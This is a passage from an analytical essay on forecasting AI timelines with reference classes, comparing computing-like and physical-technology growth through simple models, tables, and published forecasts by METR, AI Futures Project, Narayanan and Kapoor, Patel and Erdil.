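By those features, chips still belong with computing and reactors with physical technology, while a data center has features of both. Choosing a reference class early prevents cheating but not mistakes. For example, Gates compared robots with personal computers in 2007, long before the outcome was clear, but household robots didn't follow the same path.

**Are there enough independent cases?** For construction, physical technology wins easily, because Flyvbjerg's database holds more than 16,000 projects. Computing has long records but few independent members, since disks, transistors and memory chips share customers, suppliers and ideas. If n cases have an average correlation of r, they are worth roughly

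n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent cases. Farmer and Lafond's data include four kinds of electronic hardware. If r were 0.8, those four would count as about 1.2. That doesn't weaken the case for extending the chip trend, which has its own long record. It does weaken the claim that any new information technology will improve as fast as chips have.

Even fewer cases show how such technologies affect an economy. Commentators often compare AI with electrification, which took decades to produce economic gains. The economist Paul Krugman would give equal weight to the postwar productivity boom, which didn't come from radical new technologies, and to the computing boom of the 1990s and 2000s, which faded early. These three episodes followed different patterns, so they can't settle how fast AI will spread.

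**Has the class predicted well before?** *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) tests its classes on company records from 1950 to 2019, using data that was not used to choose them. Past technology forecasts allow only a cruder check. Forecasts about computing were more accurate than others, which supports using the computing class for the price and performance of hardware. Forecasts about robots mostly came true late or not at all, which supports using the physical class for machines.

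AI forecasts show a similar split between capabilities and use. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published predictions through 2026. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call the technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that those about social effects generally pointed in the wrong direction. Their praise carries some weight because they disagree with Kokotajlo about where AI is heading. But no reference class has a record of correctly predicting when AI will be able to do all human work, and Simon's early attempt missed by decades.

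### Extending the trends

Forecasters who extend trends in compute and test scores put AI in the computing class. Their argument has three premises:

1. Effective compute will keep growing quickly for some years.
2. Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, rise as effective compute grows.
3. An AI system with high enough scores can do the corresponding work.

The third premise is the weakest. Narayanan and Kapoor discussed it in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with Kokotajlo and two of his coauthors on *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI automates its own research and soon far surpasses people. All five writers expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the benchmarks measure what jobs require. An AI system could be superhuman at SWE-Bench, which tests whether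 it can fix reported software problems, and still be unable to replace a software engineer.

*AI 2027* replies that the gap between scores and useful work is real but smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor think. It also gives more weight to benchmarks built from AI research tasks, which are closer to the work it is mainly meant to predict. This is a good answer if the gap is stable, because a fixed gap only delays the date. But if every solved benchmark turns out to have left out some harder part of the job, extrapolating the scores won't produce a date at all.

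### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor put AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* and its follow-up make roughly this argument:

1. AI's benefits and harms come from its use, not its development.
2. Widespread use takes four steps. Developers improve a model, companies build products on it, individuals learn to use them, and organizations and laws adapt.
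3. Each step has its own speed limit. Many of these limits lie outside the AI system, so a better model can't remove them.

In the slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's effects to unfold over decades. Air traffic control shows how slow adoption can be, since it still depends on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. His forecast is about adoption, so it is compatible with rapid progress in the models themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor tell readers that a disappointing new model is no reason to become more sympathetic to their view.

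*AI as Normal Technology* points out that hospitals and courts mostly still use decades-old statistical methods to make predictions about people. The most serious objection is that these are the wrong adopters to study. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that the pace of adoption depends on the most aggressive users, not the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which legal professionals' use of AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Many of these people didn't wait for their institutions to approve a system.

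Narayanan and Kapoor answer that having access to a tool, or trying it, is different from relying on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In an American Medical Association survey that year, about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. That is far below the 76% in the other survey, probably because the two surveys asked about different things. AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. All these figures are too old to show how deeply people rely on AI today.

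The two groups also disagree about whether AI must learn slowly in the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor note that self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how fast each round of testing could grow. AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so an AI system that learned as efficiently from experience wouldn't need decades of data. More efficient learning would shorten training, but the system would still have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to prove that fatal crashes are rare.

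In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens makes the separate criticism that gradual effects alone wouldn't make AI similar to past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are only recommending that people treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. But that is still a choice of reference class, and slow adoption is only one point of resemblance.

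A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Naming a test in advance is good practice, but "fairly general" is vague enough that both sides could say the result supports them.

### AI that belongs to no past class

AI Futures Project thinks history stops being a guide once AI can do AI research. People had to make each improvement to past technologies such as electric motors, so the rates of progress in those technologies partly reflect how fast people work. Those rates would no longer apply if an AI system could do its developers' work, because it would improve its successor without them, and that successor would improve the next one.

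Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. The joint statement in Asterisk defines "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do virtually everything people do, as well as the best people but faster and cheaper. All five authors agree that AI is a normal technology until then, but would not be if strong AGI arrived within a decade.

They disagree about whether AI can get there by improving itself. Narayanan and Kapoor object that self-improvement can't remove obstacles outside the system, such as the need to learn from real organizations and experiments. They also note that AI developers already rely heavily on AI, so they expect automation to increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. AI Futures Project agrees there will be no sudden jump but says continuous progress can still be extremely fast. It adds that AI companies are lightly regulated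 and good at using their own products, so the usual barriers to adoption hardly apply to them. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve self-improvement.

The concession is important, but it concerns what happens after research-capable AI arrives. Claiming that such AI has no precedent doesn't help anyone estimate when it will arrive. Promoters of large projects also like to call them unique, and Flyvbjerg found that projects described this way tend to have larger overruns than others. Even an unprecedented AI system would run on chips and electricity, which both have long histories.

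### Giving each class a probability

When asked how to choose a class, Kahneman advised using several and thinking harder if they disagree, according to *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023). One way to combine classes that disagree is to give each a probability of being the right one:

P = w × P(computing) + (1 − w) × P(physical)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will progress like computing and a 40% chance that it will progress like physical technology. The forecaster also thinks AI has a 70% chance of reaching some level within ten years if it progresses like computing, and a 10% chance if it progresses like physical technology. The combined chance is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10% = 46%.

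A forecaster who combines the two classes should average their probabilities, not their dates. If one class implies a wait of 6 years and the other 40, the weighted average of the dates could be about 20 years, even though arrival around then may be unlikely under both classes. Averaging the probabilities gives a forecast with two peaks, one near 6 years and one near 40.

The weights should also change as evidence comes in. Tom Davidson's 2021 model for Open Philanthropy treats each year since 1956 as an attempt to build AGI. It gives the first attempt a chance of 1/X, chosen by looking at classes such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. With Davidson's preferred settings, the chance of n failures in a row is about

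(X − 1) / (X − 1 + n)

*Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* discusses what happens when a forecaster also allows for the possibility that AGI can't exist. Suppose they initially give this a 20% chance and set X at 100. The 64 failures up to 2020 had a probability of 99/163, or 61%, if AGI is possible and were certain if it isn't, so the chance that AGI is impossible rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.61), or 29%.

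If the forecaster had been more optimistic and given AGI an even chance of arriving in the first year, 64 failures would have been very surprising, and the chance that AGI is impossible would rise above 90%. The chance of AGI by 2036 would then be 1.6%, compared with 6.3% under the cautious assumption. A reference class that implied early success should therefore lose most of its weight if that success doesn't happen.

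These percentages are a poor guide to AI today, because the model counts a year of rapid progress as a failure, just like a year of no progress. *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* notes that the result depends mostly on the first-year chance and the reference classes used to set it. A commenter there argues that "first trial" has no clear meaning.

### Splitting AI into inputs

A forecaster who mixes reference classes treats AI as belonging wholly to one of them, without knowing which. This often misdescribes the uncertainty, because AI depends on both computing and physical technology. In the discussion below his essay, Manheim says that weighting the classes is better than nothing, but that the real solution is a causal model, with reference classes supplying the numbers. For AI, that means forecasting algorithms, chips, buildings and power separately, then combining the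 forecasts.

How a forecaster combines reference classes can matter more than which classes they choose. Suppose that over the next five years, algorithms have an 80% chance of improving enough for some goal, chips have a 60% chance, and the power supply has a 30% chance.

| How the inputs combine | Chance if they are independent | Chance if they succeed or fail together as far as possible |
|---|---|---|
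| The goal requires all three | 14% | 30% |
| Any one of them is enough | 94% | 80% |

If the goal requires all three inputs, its chance can't be higher than the chance for power, the slowest input. If any one input is enough, the goal's chance can't be lower than the chance for algorithms, the fastest. Averaging the three figures with equal weights would give 57%, which is too high in the first case and too low in the second.

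The growth rate of output also depends on whether its inputs can replace each other. Suppose two inputs start out equal, and one grows by 50% a year and the other by 5%. After ten years, the first has grown 58-fold and the second 1.6-fold. If output requires equal amounts of both, it has also grown only 1.6-fold. If the inputs can fully replace each other and output is their average, it has grown about 30-fold and is now growing by nearly 50% a year.

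A project's date depends on the last input to reach the required amount, which isn't always a slow-growing one. The electricity supply grows slowly, for example, but AI has been able to use a rising share of it.

Much of the dispute between AI Futures Project and Narayanan and Kapoor is about whether the slowest step or the fastest adopter sets the pace. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a chain of steps that all have to happen, while AI Futures Project describes many possible adopters, any of which could be enough. Either view can be right, depending on the forecast. Cutting a country's medical costs would require most hospitals to change how they work, while automating AI research might require only one company to succeed.

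Within that company, though, the slowest step could still govern. If AI makes a share a of the research s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − a + a/s)

If half the work becomes ten times faster, the whole becomes 1.8 times faster. Even if AI did 90% of the work instantly, research would be only ten times faster, because people would still do the remaining 10%. The joint statement in Asterisk makes the same point when it predicts that partial automation will speed up research "but not dramatically so". It gives no number, so METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled could count for or against it. The limit disappears only if AI can take over every step, and even then experiments would need compute.

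Most of AI's inputs fall between the two extremes. Better algorithms and more efficient chips can replace some of the electricity a model uses, but not all of it. Estimates conflict on how far research labor can replace compute. A forecaster should calculate the result under both rules and treat the difference as part of the forecast's uncertainty.

Splitting a forecast into parts also makes the planning fallacy more likely, but the forecaster can check for it by comparing the combined forecast with whole past projects. If separate estimates for the building, the chips and the power connection imply that a campus will open faster than almost any earlier one, the forecaster has probably missed a source of delay.

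Mixing reference classes is still useful within a single input. If a forecaster doesn't know whether a new campus will run late like a wind farm or like an ordinary building, they can assign a probability to each. They can also assign probabilities to different amounts of effective compute that a scientist's job might require. No reference class provides an average for that input, so the forecaster has to spread probability over several orders of magnitude. The choice between computing and physical technology affects only how long it takes to cover that range.

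## How many years does the choice add to a timeline estimate?

Choosing physical technology instead of computing as the reference class adds almost nothing to a timeline if advanced AI is close, about three years if it is moderately far off, and about nine if it is far off. These figures come from a simple model with illustrative growth rates. The effect could vanish if AI speeds up its own software research enough. It is much larger for forecasts of robots and factories than for forecasts of what AI can do.

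### A simple model

Suppose a capability arrives once developers have enough effective compute for it. Measured in orders of magnitude, growth from hardware and growth from software simply add:

years to the capability = orders of magnitude still needed / (yearly growth from hardware + yearly growth from software)

In the computing-like case, hardware adds 0.65 orders of magnitude every year and software adds 0.5, for a total of 1.15. In the physical case, growth continues at that pace for two years. Hardware then adds only 0.15 a year, and software slows to 0.25 because researchers have less new compute for experiments. In the mixed case, hardware slows the same way but software keeps adding 0.5.

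All three cases gain 2.3 orders of magnitude in the first two years. If the capability is 4 orders of magnitude away, 1.7 remain. In the physical case, progress then continues at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so the rest takes another 4.25 years, for a total of about 6.3.

| Orders of magnitude needed | Computing-like | Mixed | Physical | Physical minus computing-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 0 |
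| 4 | 3.5 years | 4.6 years | 6.3 years | 2.8 years |
| 6 | 5.2 years | 7.7 years | 11.3 years | 6.0 years |
| 8 | 7.0 years | 10.8 years | 16.3 years | 9.3 years |

Anything within 2.3 orders of magnitude arrives before the slowdown, so the choice of reference class doesn't affect its date. Beyond that, each order of magnitude adds 1.6 years to the gap between the computing-like and physical cases.

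More than half of the nine-year gap at 8 orders of magnitude depends on software progress slowing. If hardware alone slows, the wait grows from 7 years to about 11, and if software slows too, it grows to 16. If AI instead doubled the pace of software progress from 0.5 to 1.0 orders of magnitude a year, just as hardware slowed to 0.15, the total would still be 1.15 and the wait would not grow.

The estimate also depends on when the slowdown starts. If fast growth lasted four years instead of two, the physical case would take 12.5 years instead of 16.3 to cover 8 orders of magnitude.

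The rates are illustrative but close to current estimates. Hardware growth of 0.65 orders of magnitude a year is about 4.5-fold, slightly below the fivefold growth in the largest training runs. Software growth of 0.5 is about threefold, at the low end of published estimates. The hardware growth of 0.15 after the slowdown is about 1.4-fold, roughly what more efficient chips would provide if AI's power supply stopped growing. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) starts with compute growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold. Together these give 1.11 orders of magnitude a year, close to the 1.15 used here, but with software contributing more.

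The distance to advanced AI is much less certain than the growth rates. In METR's model, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. METR assumes that moving from 50% to 73% of tasks takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. On the same curve, moving from 50% to 99% takes between 3 and 8.4 orders of magnitude more effective compute. Depending on where in that range the distance falls, the choice of reference class could add about one year or ten.

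### The mean, the median and an uncertain threshold

Suppose a forecaster gives the computing-like case a 60% chance and the physical case a 40% chance. If the capability is 8 orders of magnitude away, the mean wait is

0.6 × 7.0 + 0.4 × 16.3 = 10.7 years

The median is 7.0 years, because there is a 60% chance that the capability will arrive by then. For a capability 4 orders away, the mean is 4.6 years and the median is 3.5.

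The mean falls at a time when no arrival is expected in either case, but the median does not reflect how late the arrival is in the physical case, and a small change in the probabilities can move it by years. If the forecaster lowered the chance of the computing-like case from 51% to 49%, the median would jump from 7 years to 16, while the mean would rise by about two months.

The jump disappears when the forecaster is also unsure of the threshold. Suppose thresholds of 4, 6 and 8 orders of magnitude are equally likely. With 60% weight on computing and 40% on physical technology, the median is 6.3 years and the mean is 7.6. Swapping the weights raises the median only to 7.0 and the mean to 8.8. A forecaster this unsure of the threshold gains little from debating whether computing deserves 60% or 40%.

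Real forecasts have the same lopsided shape. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland, one of the group's researchers, gave a median of mid-2032 for the full automation of coding, with a 10% chance that it would happen by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would not happen until after 2085. The late date is ten times as far from the median as the early one, so the mean would fall well after 2032.

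### How earlier models set the date

Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" combined a threshold with growth rates in much the same way. It estimated the compute needed to train something like the human brain, allowed for better algorithms, and gave a median estimate of 2050. A later model by Davidson used the same kind of threshold but also included AI speeding up AI research as it automated more of the work. With Davidson's preferred settings, it predicted AGI in 2040. Epoch AI's GATE, a related model, gives 2034.

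According to AI Futures Project, both compute and algorithms improved faster than Davidson had expected, and updating the model with the corrected growth rates moves its median about ten years earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The choice between the computing-like and physical cases adds as many years at 8 orders of magnitude.

Davidson's 2021 model, described earlier, counts years of failed attempts instead of compute, so a boom or slump in chip-making would not change its estimate. That makes it a useful check on forecasts that depend heavily on compute, but it can't show how many years a slowdown would add.

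### When hardware slows, does everything slow?

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) forecast how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of software task that an AI system can complete with a given success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. In their model, a longer horizon requires more effective compute, and algorithms improve only as fast as developers expand their compute for experiments, so if compute growth halves, software progress and the growth of the time horizon eventually halve too.

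They applied this rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the old trend implies. The delay is longer for the more reliable AI because it is further away, so more of the progress towards it happens after compute growth slows.

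This case is more pessimistic than the physical case above. If hardware growth falls from 0.65 to 0.15 orders of magnitude a year and software growth slows in proportion, their combined growth falls to about 0.27 orders of magnitude a year, rather than 0.4. A threshold 4 orders of magnitude away would then take 8.4 years to reach, and one 8 orders away would take more than 23.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that ten times the effective compute makes the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, about 2.8 times longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o1 model at 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a month. On Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, those doublings would require 5.3 orders of magnitude more effective compute. At 1.15 orders of magnitude a year, that would take 4.6 years, close to the 4.8 years that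 the paper got by extending the trend in time horizons. In the physical case, it would take 9.5 years.

The evidence for the link is suggestive but limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. The time horizon rose with compute at about the same rate in both families, though it leveled off somewhat for the largest models. If that leveling off is real, a slowdown causes a longer delay. In a version of the forecast that includes the leveling off, the one-week milestone comes seven years late instead of two.

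The dates themselves look too late, because they extend a trend in which the time horizon doubled every seven months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) puts the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

Whether research labor can make up for missing compute matters more. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, they found that halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But they assumed that OpenAI's staff would grow 1.6-fold a year. AI agents could expand the supply of research labor much faster than hiring does, and the main model excludes that possibility by design.

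METR's model includes AI labor but assumes that growth in compute will slow. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and twofold in 2030, and the rate then falls gradually to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. Growth in human staff drops from 100% a year to 10%. The median date for automating 99% of AI research is still 2032. Thomas Kwa, who built the model, thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

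Kwa's result doesn't depend on labor being a good substitute for compute. The model gives labor only 12% to 35% of the weight in research. When AI can do 99% of the tasks, people can concentrate on the last 1%, which multiplies their effective labor by 100 but makes research only about 1.6 to 5 times faster. The date is early mainly because much of the growth comes before the slowdown and compute keeps growing afterward. Kwa found that the date was most sensitive to how quickly new ideas become harder to find and how much effective compute each step of automation requires. He called the parameter values educated guesses and said he didn't put much weight on the exact year.

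### A six-week delay that costs three days

The AI Futures Project's model is more detailed. It first estimates when AI will fully automate coding, then when AI will match the best people at choosing and interpreting experiments, and finally how fast AI will improve after that. It allows for slower growth in chips, energy, investment and staff. In most of its simulations, software provides more than half of the progress toward AGI. But in some, AI's self-improvement tapers off and further progress has to wait for more compute.

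At the end of November 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay its next pretraining run by six weeks. The group used the model to estimate how long this would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median of two to three days, which the group considers a slight underestimate.

Delaying one training run by six weeks sets progress back only three days because research continues in the meantime. In the simple model, stopping all hardware growth for six weeks while software kept improving would set progress back a little over three weeks. Delaying one training run has a smaller effect because the company can still run experiments on its chips and receive new ones.

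Limits on research have a larger effect. Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months. As in the simple model, more distant milestones are delayed more.

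A lasting cut in compute would cause a longer delay. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that limiting research on new capabilities to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. In its example, a company spends 64% of its compute on that research, so the limit is a fourfold cut. Hardware growth of 0.65 orders of magnitude a year would make up for that in roughly a year. A one-time cut, like a late campus, therefore causes a fixed delay, whereas the delay from slower growth keeps increasing for as long as growth stays slow.

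Forecasts from the same model can also change quickly for reasons unrelated to chips or power. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he was impressed by a new Anthropic model and had lowered the task length that automated coding requires from three years to one. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added other ways to set the threshold, including how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody knew what task length corresponds to automated coding.

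In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's report on Anthropic to calculate that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November. They now expect an AI that can replace all human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The size of the surprise is a reason both to take short timelines seriously and not to trust the model's exact dates.

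*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variation on their model. It keeps compute growing by about 180% a year but assumes that AI improves only slowly at research whose results are hard to check, such as judging whether a better test score means a more useful system. That assumption delays the automation of white-collar work by 20 months, from June 2027 to February 2029.

### Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040

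In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said in a discussion with Kokotajlo that his median estimate for full automation was 2040.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI replaces all human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
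| Mowshowitz | AI replaces all human AI researchers | Just under a 50% chance in 2027 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| METR | AI automates 99% of AI research | Median of 2032 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Part of the ten-year difference between Patel's and Erdil's estimates comes from their use of different milestones. Full automation requires more than matching experts, especially if it includes physical work. But Patel and Erdil also disagree about how much progress a fixed supply of computing can support.

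In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects many years of AI progress to happen in one year once AI can do the work of the best AI researchers. Patel argues from AI's recent success in mathematics. AI is best at well-defined problems with answers that a computer can check, and Patel thinks AI research consists largely of such problems. For example, a researcher can test whether a new training method lowers a model's error on text the model hasn't seen, without a theory of why the method works. Patel also cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from under 1% in February.

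To give a sense of scale, Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, imagines a single year with as much progress as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, which came out about six years apart. At the illustrative rates, six years bring 6.9 orders of magnitude of effective compute, and one year of hardware growth supplies 0.65. Software would have to supply the other 6.25 orders of magnitude in a year, more than 12 times its usual pace. Chip factories and power plants can't accelerate like that within a year, so Patel's date depends on software being able to speed up that much.

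According to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the "software-only singularity", a scenario in which the self-sustaining acceleration described earlier continues for many orders of magnitude on the same chips and real-world data. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

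Erdil and Patel disagree mainly about how much compute and data progress needs, not about how many chips or power plants companies will build. Erdil thinks it needs more, so he could accept every forecast of data-center construction that favors Patel and still expect a longer wait. Even a severe hardware slowdown that began in 2029 would hardly matter if Patel is right. But if Erdil is right, hardware growth remains important for more than a decade, and the choice of reference class could move the date by many years.

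The simple model can also be run backward to find how far away the threshold must be for a given arrival date. If software didn't accelerate, arrival at the start of 2030 would imply a threshold about 3 orders of magnitude away, whichever reference class is right. Arrival at the start of 2040 would imply a threshold 15 orders away in the computing-like case, 9.5 in the mixed case or 6.7 in the physical case. A forecaster can reach 2040 by believing that AI has a long way to go or that hardware will soon slow down. New evidence about power plants should change only the second kind of forecast.

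Data could also be a limit. Patel discusses the objection that researchers need suitable data and tests before they can train AI on a vague goal. Patel replies that most improvements in training data have come from better filtering and from text that AI models generate, which AI researchers can produce without experts from other fields. That answer works well for language and code, but less well for skills that people learn by handling objects or knowledge that companies acquire only by trying a product on customers.

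Erdil's forecast also shows why a single date can mislead. Its median is 2040, but Patel summarizes Erdil's chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 as about 20%. The forecast resembles the weighted one above, with one cluster of early outcomes and another group spread over decades.

### Why dates for machines move more than dates for capabilities

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes the time until developers have a system with some capability from the time until that system affects the physical world. The second also includes the time needed to build the machines, a step that may belong to a different reference class.

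Suppose a robot needs AI that is 4 orders of magnitude away, and that robots of this kind already do 0.1% of the work they could do. Reaching 50% would take 500 times as many robots. Growth usually slows as a market fills up, so the waits below are minimums.

| Yearly growth in the number of robots | Years from 0.1% to 50% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9 |
| 50% | 15 |
| 20% | 34 |

If the AI arrives on the computing-like schedule and the number of robots then doubles every year, robots reach 50% in about 12 years. If the AI arrives on the physical schedule and the number of robots grows by 20% a year, they take about 40 years. The deployment dates are therefore 28 years apart, although the AI dates differ by less than three years. Waymo's fleet has recently roughly doubled each year, while the number of industrial robots in use grew by only 9% in 2025.

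This assumes that manufacturers start expanding only when the AI is ready. They may start earlier with less capable robots, which would shorten both waits. They may also have to wait for safety approval or factories, which would lengthen both waits.

Very capable AI might also change the growth rate. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) proposes measuring this by how many years of ordinary progress in physical technology would happen in each calendar year after AI automated all the intellectual work of science. If the number were ten, and manufacturing sped up as much as research, the 34-year wait would shrink to less than three and a half years. If it were 1.2, the wait would still be 28 years.

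Cotra describes people who agree that such AI might arrive in 2028 but disagree widely about what would happen next. Some expect it to produce, within months or even days, technologies that would otherwise have taken centuries. Others expect a slower feedback loop, because AI must first automate the factories and power plants it depends on, but still expect the world to be unrecognizable within years. Skeptics expect research to speed up modestly or just continue at its old pace. The date of physical change is therefore more uncertain than the date of the capability, because it also depends on how quickly the change follows.

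Office work is less exposed to the problem, because new models can run in data centers that already exist.

Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Even if AI gains this ability by then, the year in which most homes have such a robot will depend on how fast companies can build them.
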